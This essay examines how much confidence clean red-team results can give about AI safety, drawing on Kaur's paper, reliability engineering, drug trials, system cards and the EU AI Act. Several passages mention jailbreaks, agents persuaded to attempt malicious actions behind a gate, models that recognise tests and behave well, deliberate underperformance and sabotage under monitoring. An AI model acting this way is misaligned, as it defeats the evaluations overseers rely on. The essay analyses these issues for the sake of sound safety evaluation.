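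Some engineers had hoped to predict a program's reliability from the bugs they had already fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this with an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation standard after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testers find common bugs first, so each further improvement takes longer. A developer who patches jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) as people report them faces the same problem, and retraining the model may also introduce new weaknesses.

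Looking back after almost two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers could now simulate very long tests. But they argued that other doubts then become the main concern, such as whether the "test oracle", which decides whether each output is correct, can be trusted. For AI, the oracle is the scoring rule, and it is much less reliable than a check on a flight computer's arithmetic.

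### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock asked the same question about self-driving cars in 2016, in a report for the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start from the US death rate on the roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, their formula for the number of failure-free miles is the same as the one for capping false certification at 5%, with miles in place of prompts:

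n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If *p* is the human death rate per mile, this gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. The same formula gives much smaller numbers for commoner events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles required | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
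| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 26 days |

Test-driving can certify a car for crashes but not for deaths, and Kaur draws the same boundary for red-team evaluations. The required mileages are also minimums, because they assume the car has no failures, and a car only as safe as a human driver would almost never drive that far without one. To measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015.

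Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They call for new testing methods, and for regulations that can change as evidence comes in, because some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale.

### The comparison with drug trials

Kaur's own precedent is medicine. She writes that early drug regulators treated small trials without side effects as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for pre-registered trials with enough statistical power. Medical researchers still found trials useful, but learned to calculate how much each one could show.

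In Kaur's terms, the thalidomide disaster was a failure of representative testing, which makes it a poor example of what happens when a trial is too small. Doctors gave the drug to pregnant women in the late 1950s as a sedative and for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with damaged limbs. The harm was common among babies whose mothers took the drug during a few early weeks of pregnancy, but a trial that enrolled no pregnant women would have missed this harm even with a million patients. Pre-registration of trials became a general requirement only in the 2000s.

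Medicine handles rare side effects differently from the approach Kaur describes. It uses trials to establish a drug's benefits and common side effects, and monitoring after approval to find the rare ones. By the rule of three, a trial with 3,000 patients and no cases of liver failure leaves open a rate of one in 1,000. Regulators approve such drugs anyway when the benefits seem large enough, and rely on doctors to report harms that appear once millions of people take them.

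Kaur's other medical lesson, about surrogate endpoints, fits AI better. A surrogate endpoint is an easily measured substitute for the outcome doctors care about, such as blood pressure for strokes. It supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients who will take the drug. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but a trial found that more patients died on two of them than on a placebo.

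A model's refusal rate on a benchmark is a surrogate for the harm it will do in use. Medical researchers can check a surrogate against the number of deaths, but AI developers have no count of catastrophes to check theirs against.

### Belief before the test

If a clean record can supply only part of the confidence that a system needs, the rest has to come from what people knew beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much. They began with an observer who has no view about a program's failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After *t₀* hours without a failure, this observer's probability of another *t* clean hours is

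t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for a thousand more. An observer would need to see a million hours without failure before giving it even odds of lasting another million.

Someone with a favourable prior belief needs less testing, but the prior has to be very favourable. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees a program run for a thousand hours and then believes there is a 50% probability that it will run for a million. That observer must have started at about 46%, so the test raised the probability by only about four percentage points.

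Vague or cautious priors can also mislead. Suppose a surgeon must choose between a new operation, with no deaths in 100 patients, and an old one with a well-measured death rate of 2%. Treating the 3% upper bound as the new operation's death rate would favour the old one, even though the absence of deaths is mildly encouraging about the new one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds chosen for caution can mislead people who use them in later decisions. It says it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends putting all the available information into the prior.

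Candour may not help an AI developer much. Engineers who assess a new bridge know how thousands of similar bridges behaved. Developers know how earlier models behaved in ordinary use, but those models were less capable, so their record provides little evidence about a catastrophe they could not have caused.

### Design, process and redundancy

The standard for aircraft software that Littlewood and Strigini discuss sets no required error rate, on the grounds that no available method gives results worthy of enough confidence. It prescribes good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

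Good development practice is weaker evidence of a system's reliability than it sounds. If we knew nothing about a development method beforehand, and all *n* systems built with it have met their reliability targets, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%, which leaves a one in 12 chance that the next system misses its target. AI developers can document their training data, safety training and reviews, but they have few comparable models to count and can't say which past models met a standard of one failure in a billion.

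In principle, redundancy can support stronger reliability claims. Two independent shutdown systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million. British nuclear guidelines in 1991 could forbid engineers to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software because the plant had separate protection, so nobody needed to prove the software was more reliable than that.

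The multiplication works only if the systems fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at very low failure rates. Separate teams of programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and two filters on an AI model would likewise tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose a tenth of attacks are hard to recognise, each filter misses a random 10% of those, and neither misses any of the rest. Each filter then misses one attack in 100. If their failures were independent, both would miss one attack in 10,000, but in this example both miss one in 1,000.

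Developers already surround their models with filters, monitors and account bans, so they can use redundancy, but some layers add little. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports tests in which attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no added safeguard. A separate guard model cut this to 3%, but five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference.

### Proof

NASA drew a more radical conclusion from Butler and Finelli's work. It argued that developers of life-critical systems have "no choice" but to use formal methods, because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion. Developers using these methods treat a program as a mathematical object and prove that it meets a specification. One proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester would think of.

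Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof may contain a mistake, though better tools can make this less likely. They also object that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system with it in mind. Nobody designs a language model that way. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no one has written a formal definition of "harmful answer" for a proof to use.

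Researchers have managed partial versions. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, build a tree of the ways a model might continue its answer, up to a fixed length. An automatic evaluator labels the ends of the branches, and a program computes the exact probability, within the tree, of reaching a harmful one. But the labels depend on the evaluator, and the tree leaves out longer answers. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers mathematical guarantees for detectors of harmful text. These guarantees hold only for particular kinds of change to a prompt, do not cover attacks that insert or delete text, and do not certify a whole deployed system.

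Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around a model. An AI agent has to call a tool to send money or delete a file, and a conventional program can act as a gate that allows or blocks the call. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares two defences that each stopped all of the same attacks: a prompt telling the agent not to act without authorisation, and a gate that checked a record the attacker could not alter.

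Over seven rounds of increasingly strong attacks, neither defence let a malicious action through. But the attacks persuaded the agent behind the gate to attempt a malicious action in 83.3% of cases, and the gate blocked every attempt. With the prompt alone, the agent made such attempts in 36.7% of cases, and none succeeded only because the agent stopped short of a complete action each time. *The Same Zero* predicts that a stronger attack will break the prompt, while breaking the gate would require tampering with the record. The prediction is plausible, but Kaur's formula could not have produced it, because the formula uses only the test results and the gate's advantage comes from its design.

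A gate still needs the right rules. *NOMOS* (2026) converts a company's written policy into a gate and verifies the gate before use. On retail tasks, 52 of 239 successful runs broke a rule without the gate, compared with 11 of 229 with it. The gate also blocked many legitimate actions. When researchers replayed successful runs on retail and airline tasks, a judge model that read the full policy classified 57 of 109 refused actions as permissible. The weak point here is translating the policy into rules, as Littlewood and Strigini would have expected. A gate of this kind also can't stop a model from explaining how to make a poison, because the harm comes from the model's words rather than from an action the gate could block.

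### Release in stages

In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could begin operating under a less strict requirement. Allowing this would be an openly political choice about acceptable risk, and no one would have to claim more than the technical evidence supports.

Their formula for an observer with no prior view shows why a gradual release makes sense. If we count conversations instead of hours, a million without a failure give a 99% chance that the next 10,000 will also have none, but only a 0.1% chance for the next billion. A developer can therefore release a model to a few people, wait, and expand a little at a time. On these assumptions, a failure is still very likely before the model reaches a billion conversations, but it will probably happen while the developer is watching and can stop the expansion.

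AI developers can use this method more easily than car makers can, because they can log conversations and withdraw a hosted model within hours. They cannot, however, recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded. The method fails for two kinds of harm. Someone who obtains instructions for a weapon will not report the failure, so it may be missing from the record. And if a single failure could be catastrophic, developers cannot wait for one to happen and then learn from it.

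### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

Nuclear, railway and defence engineers often gather their evidence into a safety case, an argument that divides one broad claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. A reader who disagrees can point to the claim they think fails.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The top claim is that the assistant with its safeguards does not raise the expected harm above a threshold. The paper considers only "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

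The imaginary developer starts with a red team, but does not need every attack to fail. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests succeed for a given number of hours spent. A banned red-teamer would stop producing data, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get around an account ban, and the developer adds that time to the red-teamers' totals.

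An "uplift model" then converts hours into risk. In an invented example, 100 novices a year attempt an attack, and each spends three months on it. Without the assistant, each has a 0.1% chance of success, which gives 0.1 successful attacks a year. With an unprotected assistant, the chance is 2%, or two successful attacks a year. If getting past the safeguards takes two of the three months, the remaining month might give a 0.3% chance, or 0.3 successful attacks a year. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.2 successful attacks a year, and the developer compares the expected harm from those with the threshold.

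If someone publishes a jailbreak that takes an hour, the safeguards no longer prevent most of the two attacks a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep testing after release, using whatever methods appear on social media and black markets. The developer must forecast the risk a month ahead, and fix the safeguards or restrict access before the risk crosses the threshold.

This answers a regulator's question better than a clean benchmark does, because it concerns attackers who keep trying. It also plans for the discovery of a better procedure, which partly addresses Barnett and Thiergart's objection that someone may later find one. But it relies on several claims that are hard to support: that the red team is more skilled than the novices, that the requests are representative, and that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. The estimates of how many people would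 attempt an attack, and how long they would persist, come partly from surveys of experts, and an error in those estimates could outweigh any precision in the red-team results.

### How would different ceilings combine?

Kaur sees her work as a component for such arguments. A safety case combines several sources of evidence, and she calculates the most that one source can contribute. She suggests that researchers could work out ceilings for the others too, including studies of a model's internal activity, trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, and structured expert judgement. A safety case would then be unsound "in a precise sense" if its stated confidence exceeded what all its ceilings together allow. She has not worked out how to combine the ceilings, and doubts whether the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative argument.

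Bits of evidence from different sources can be added when the sources are independent for each kind of model. A clean run of AdvBench provides 3.78 bits if the unacceptable failure rate is one in a hundred and the acceptable rate is half that. One clean campaign by Kaur's discriminating red team provides 3.17 bits. Together they divide the odds that the model is risky by about 124, so someone who started at even odds would end with a probability below 1%.

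If a tenth of risky models recognise both tests and behave perfectly, a risky model has a 10% chance of passing both. An acceptable model has only about a 7% chance, because it would usually fail at least one AdvBench prompt. Two clean results would then raise the probability that the model is risky from 50% to 60%, instead of lowering it. Neither ceiling would reveal that the tests share this weakness.

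Adding bounds can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the caution in the rule of three compounds when people combine several bounds. If a model passes 300 prompts in each of ten categories, each category's bound is 1%, and the ten bounds add up to 10%. But if the ten harm rates added up to more than 1%, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 prompts, so the correct bound on the sum is 1%.

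Littlewood and Strigini deal with shared assumptions cautiously, by estimating the probability that an assumption is false and counting every such case as a failure. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, provided that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If there is a 1% chance that it doesn't, the case can show only that the chance of disaster is at most about 1%, and further testing under the same assumption cannot improve that figure. Experience in older fields suggests that such doubts deserve weight. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses showing accidents to be as improbable as regulators require "are so often wrong".

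## What should laboratories report, and what do regulators require?

An outsider can judge a safety claim only if the developer publishes the numbers behind it. "No harmful outputs observed" could mean that the developer tested ten prompts or ten million. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur proposes a 22-field template for developers to fill in for each model and each category of harm.

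### The reporting template

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new chatbot will explain how to commit card fraud. The testers write 100 requests, reword each one to make a family of ten, and get no harmful answers. This table groups the main fields by purpose and fills them in for the invented test:

| Purpose of the fields | Entries |
|---|---|
| What the developer tested | Instructions for card fraud, requested by an amateur; a fixed list; each prompt is one trial |
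| How many trials | 1,000 prompts, one answer to each, no harmful answers |
| How the trials are related | Families of ten; correlation of 0.1 within a family; effective sample size 526 |
| What upper bound follows, at 95% confidence | 0.30% if the prompts were independent; 0.43% allowing for the families |
| What standard the developer set | Unacceptable rate 1 in 100; acceptable rate 1 in 200; a missed danger ten times as costly as a delay; even prior odds; so τ is 0.1 |
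| How strong the evidence is | Likelihood ratio 0.0065 if independent; 0.030 allowing for the families |
| Which claim the result supports | A tenfold cut in the odds of "risky" |

If the prompts were independent, the result would divide the odds by 154 and meet the hundredfold standard in Kaur's claims table. The beta-binomial model, which accounts for the prompt families, gives a factor of only 34, so the developer can claim a tenfold reduction in the odds. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the factor would be 8.8. The result would then miss the developer's threshold, and the developer could claim at most that the chance of false certification is below 5%.

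The decision to release the chatbot therefore depends on the correlation. Kaur asks for an estimate of it "from the run" or an upper bound on it, but a run in which every answer is harmless cannot provide an estimate, because the families show no differences. The developer could estimate the correlation from an older model that failed on some of the same prompts. Otherwise the cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1, which makes the 1,000 prompts equivalent to 100 independent trials and raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 3.0%.

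The template's formula for effective sample size also contains a slip. Earlier in the paper, *m* is the number of prompts in a family, but in the template it is the number of answers per prompt. A developer who followed the template literally and drew one answer per prompt would get an effective sample size of 1,000, whatever the correlation. A separate field for family size would fix this.

Kaur wants both upper bounds in the table. She warns developers not to calculate the second by putting the effective sample size into the formula for the first, because that formula works only with a whole number of independent trials. She doesn't specify whether the bounds should be one-sided. The one-sided bound on 1,000 clean prompts is 0.30%, but a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between its two ends, reaches 0.37%. Kaur uses both kinds, so two developers could follow the template and report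 different bounds for the same result.

Two more fields are for comparing models: the smallest difference the developer wanted to detect, chosen beforehand, and the chance of detecting it. With 1,000 independent prompts per model, a developer would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Other fields concern how far the result applies beyond the test. The developer would report how much the test prompts differ from each kind of real request, how consistently the model refuses reworded requests, and how often unfamiliar types of attack succeed.

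Kaur says that laboratories already have the data needed for every field. This is true of the counts but less true of the other fields. Measuring a red team's two elicitation rates requires extra tests on reference models, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

In the last field, the developer states whether the harm might be too rare for any feasible test to detect. If so, Kaur wants the developer to declare that clean results cannot certify the model and to give the other evidence it is relying on. She says current practice has no equivalent of this field. Anthropic comes close by acknowledging that some behaviours are too rare for testing to characterise, but this is a general remark rather than an entry for a named harm.

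### Four reforms

Kaur also recommends four changes to how the field works. One is pre-registration, in which a developer announces, before deciding on release, the harms it will test for, the rates it wants to detect, how it will choose prompts and the result it will require. This prevents the developer from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. For example, a model that fails on 1% of prompts has a 37% chance of passing a list of 100 prompts. If the developer tries ten such lists, the model has a 99% chance of passing at least one, and a reader who sees only that list will be misled.

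Kaur uses "calibrated reporting" to mean publishing the completed template and stating the claim that the numbers support, instead of reporting only that nothing went wrong. A developer could start doing this on its own, and it would cost much less than the other reforms.

She also wants independent bodies to keep test sets private and control access to them, because scores on public lists tend to rise until they no longer distinguish between models. Outsiders can't check whether private prompts are varied or realistic, so the body that keeps them would have to publish facts such as the number of families and the correlation within them.

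The remaining reform is independent evaluation, which Kaur considers the only answer to a developer's conflict of interest. She wants outside evaluators to judge a test's design as well as its results. In the card-fraud example, an evaluator could ask where the 0.1 came from. A second laboratory that only reran the same 1,000 prompts would get the same clean result without questioning that figure.

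Kaur covers all four reforms in one paragraph. She doesn't say who would pay for the private test sets, or what should happen to a developer who departs from a registered plan.

### What nine company documents disclosed

Kaur reviewed nine documents in which AI companies described their own models. She found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. This is presumably Anthropic's result for Claude 2, four prompts out of 328, because it is the only such figure she discusses. None of the nine documents reported how the trials were related.

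Kaur calls the review preliminary and says she is developing it separately. She doesn't say how many harm rates she looked for in the nine documents. That number matters because one complete result out of ten would be poor, but one out of several hundred would be far worse.

Most of the documents are also old. Four date from 2023, including the reports on GPT-4 and Llama 2, and four from 2024. The newest, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out in May 2025, over a year before Kaur's paper. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model and its safety tests.)

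### System cards in 2026

Developers now publish more of what Kaur asks for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September, gives 95% confidence intervals for the results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes the test a better check on generalisation.

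OpenAI also tested the model against attackers that adapt over several messages. It reports the results for different numbers of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. These results are much more useful than a single success rate for judging the risk from a persistent attacker.

The comparison with older models is less informative. OpenAI's attacking programs generated the fixed prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. Astra's higher refusal rate is evidence that it resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but the gap probably exaggerates how much safer it is against attacks designed for Astra.

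Some reported rates are now so close to perfect that the number of trials matters a great deal. Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to make it override higher-priority instructions. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 2,100 if it failed once in 10,000 independent attempts, but about one in 8,500 if it failed 100 times in a million. Comparisons have the same problem. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That difference could easily be chance if flags fell from ten to five, but not if they fell from 1,000 to 500.

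Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its alignment tests. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to also consider the remaining failures and the model's awareness of being tested. Kaur takes a similar position, but she also calculates how much an absence of failures does establish.

The same success rate can mean very different things depending on the trial unit. Digital Applied (2026), in a guide to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of single attempts succeeded, independently and at the same rate in every scenario, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead 0.41% of scenarios had a successful attack within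 200 attempts, the same attacker would fail more than 99% of the time. Kaur's template would prevent this confusion by requiring the developer to state the unit and count failures in that unit.

The guide also lists a 0% rate of undetected sabotage when a monitor could read the model's reasoning. A 0% result from 50 independent trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8%, and one from 1,000 trials with a rate of up to 0.3%. People tend to leave out the sample size when they repeat a figure of 0%, so the developer would do better to publish the upper bound as the headline number.

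Some conclusions still come without numbers. Researchers at METR tested Claude Fable 5.1, and their findings agreed with Anthropic's own assessment. But Anthropic expresses its overall conclusion in words, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It had raised the rating because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Readers can't tell what probability either phrase stands for, or how much evidence would justify lowering the rating again.

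### What EU law requires

Kaur published her paper shortly before a milestone in EU regulation, but she never mentions the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the law firm WSGR, developers' duties for new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025, not on the date of that milestone. Developers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

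On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents, obtain access to models, and have dangerous ones withdrawn in serious cases. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Transparency rules took effect the same day, including a requirement that chatbot users be told they are not talking to a human.

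The EU has postponed its main rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These rules cover particular uses of AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring and CV sorting as examples. The delay doesn't affect the safety-testing duties of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Those duties are strictest for models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the Commission is reviewing this threshold.

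Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The article contains no statement that a model which passes is safe, and it gives no harm rate, number of trials or confidence level.

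### The Code of Practice

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted its *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the non-profit Future of Life Institute hosts the text. The chapter's lead authors expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under it.

The chapter requires evaluations to have "internal validity", meaning results that are as accurate as possible within the test. Developers may show this with, for example, "large enough sample sizes" and measurements of statistical power. The chapter doesn't specify what the sample must be large enough to detect. Kaur's formula could give the required sample size, but only after someone had chosen an unacceptable harm rate, which the chapter doesn't require. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may use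 a label such as "moderate".

Elsewhere, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does set numbers. It suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days, and it requires developers to send the AI Office at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples can help the Office understand how a test worked, but they reveal little about the harm rate. If 1% of a model's answers were harmful, five random answers would have about a 95% chance of including none. The Office can ask for a larger sample.

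In other ways, the chapter goes further than Kaur's template. The developer must match the skill of the attackers it is worried about and take steps to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. It must leave a safety margin in case the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, which could include the discovery of a new jailbreak. Kaur's template has no field for these conditions, so a completed copy could stay in circulation after an attacker had made it obsolete.

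The chapter lets good test results exempt a model from some requirements, though it doesn't treat a passed test as proof of safety. Developers normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but they may skip this if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that meets the chapter's conditions for a safe reference. One criterion is that the new model scores no higher than the older one, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities.

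A small benchmark could make that condition too easy to meet. Suppose a new model's long-run accuracy on dangerous biology questions is 55%, and the older model's is 50%. If their results are independent, the new model would score no higher than the older one on a 200-question benchmark about one time in six. Under the chapter, developers must allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide" safety margin, but it doesn't specify how wide. They must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the new model is more dangerous, so a lucky score isn't enough by itself.

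Most of the information goes to the AI Office, not the public. Developers have to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A regulator might therefore have all the counts Kaur wants while outside researchers have none.

### Biological risks as a test case

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, so even the regulator, the AI Office, cannot easily compare one company's results with another's.

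GovAI's nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting biological "uplift", which is how much a model improves people's ability to do dangerous work. They also say developers should report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse. Kaur's template would suit the safeguard reports, because testers can count how many attacks succeed and fail. It would need changes for uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Kaur says these studies probably need a different formula.

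GovAI also wants developers to evaluate "trusted access" programmes separately, since most testing has focused on the standard public release. In Kaur's terms, a different group of users sends a different mix of requests. If the developer also relaxes the safeguards for them, the model's harm rate changes too, and a clean result for the public version doesn't carry over to the trusted-access version.

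Some of the recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. A numerical requirement could also come from a harmonised EU technical standard, which could specify a number of trials or require a confidence bound. Under Article 55, developers may rely on the Code only until the EU publishes such a standard. In the meantime, the Office can ask developers for the number of independent trials behind a clean result. WSGR reports that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which it could use to make these requests.

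The Office is also preparing to run its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium that also includes GovAI. These evaluations, together with the Office's power to obtain access to models, could give the EU something like the independent evaluation that Kaur recommends. They would still need enough varied prompts to detect the harm rate that concerns the Office.
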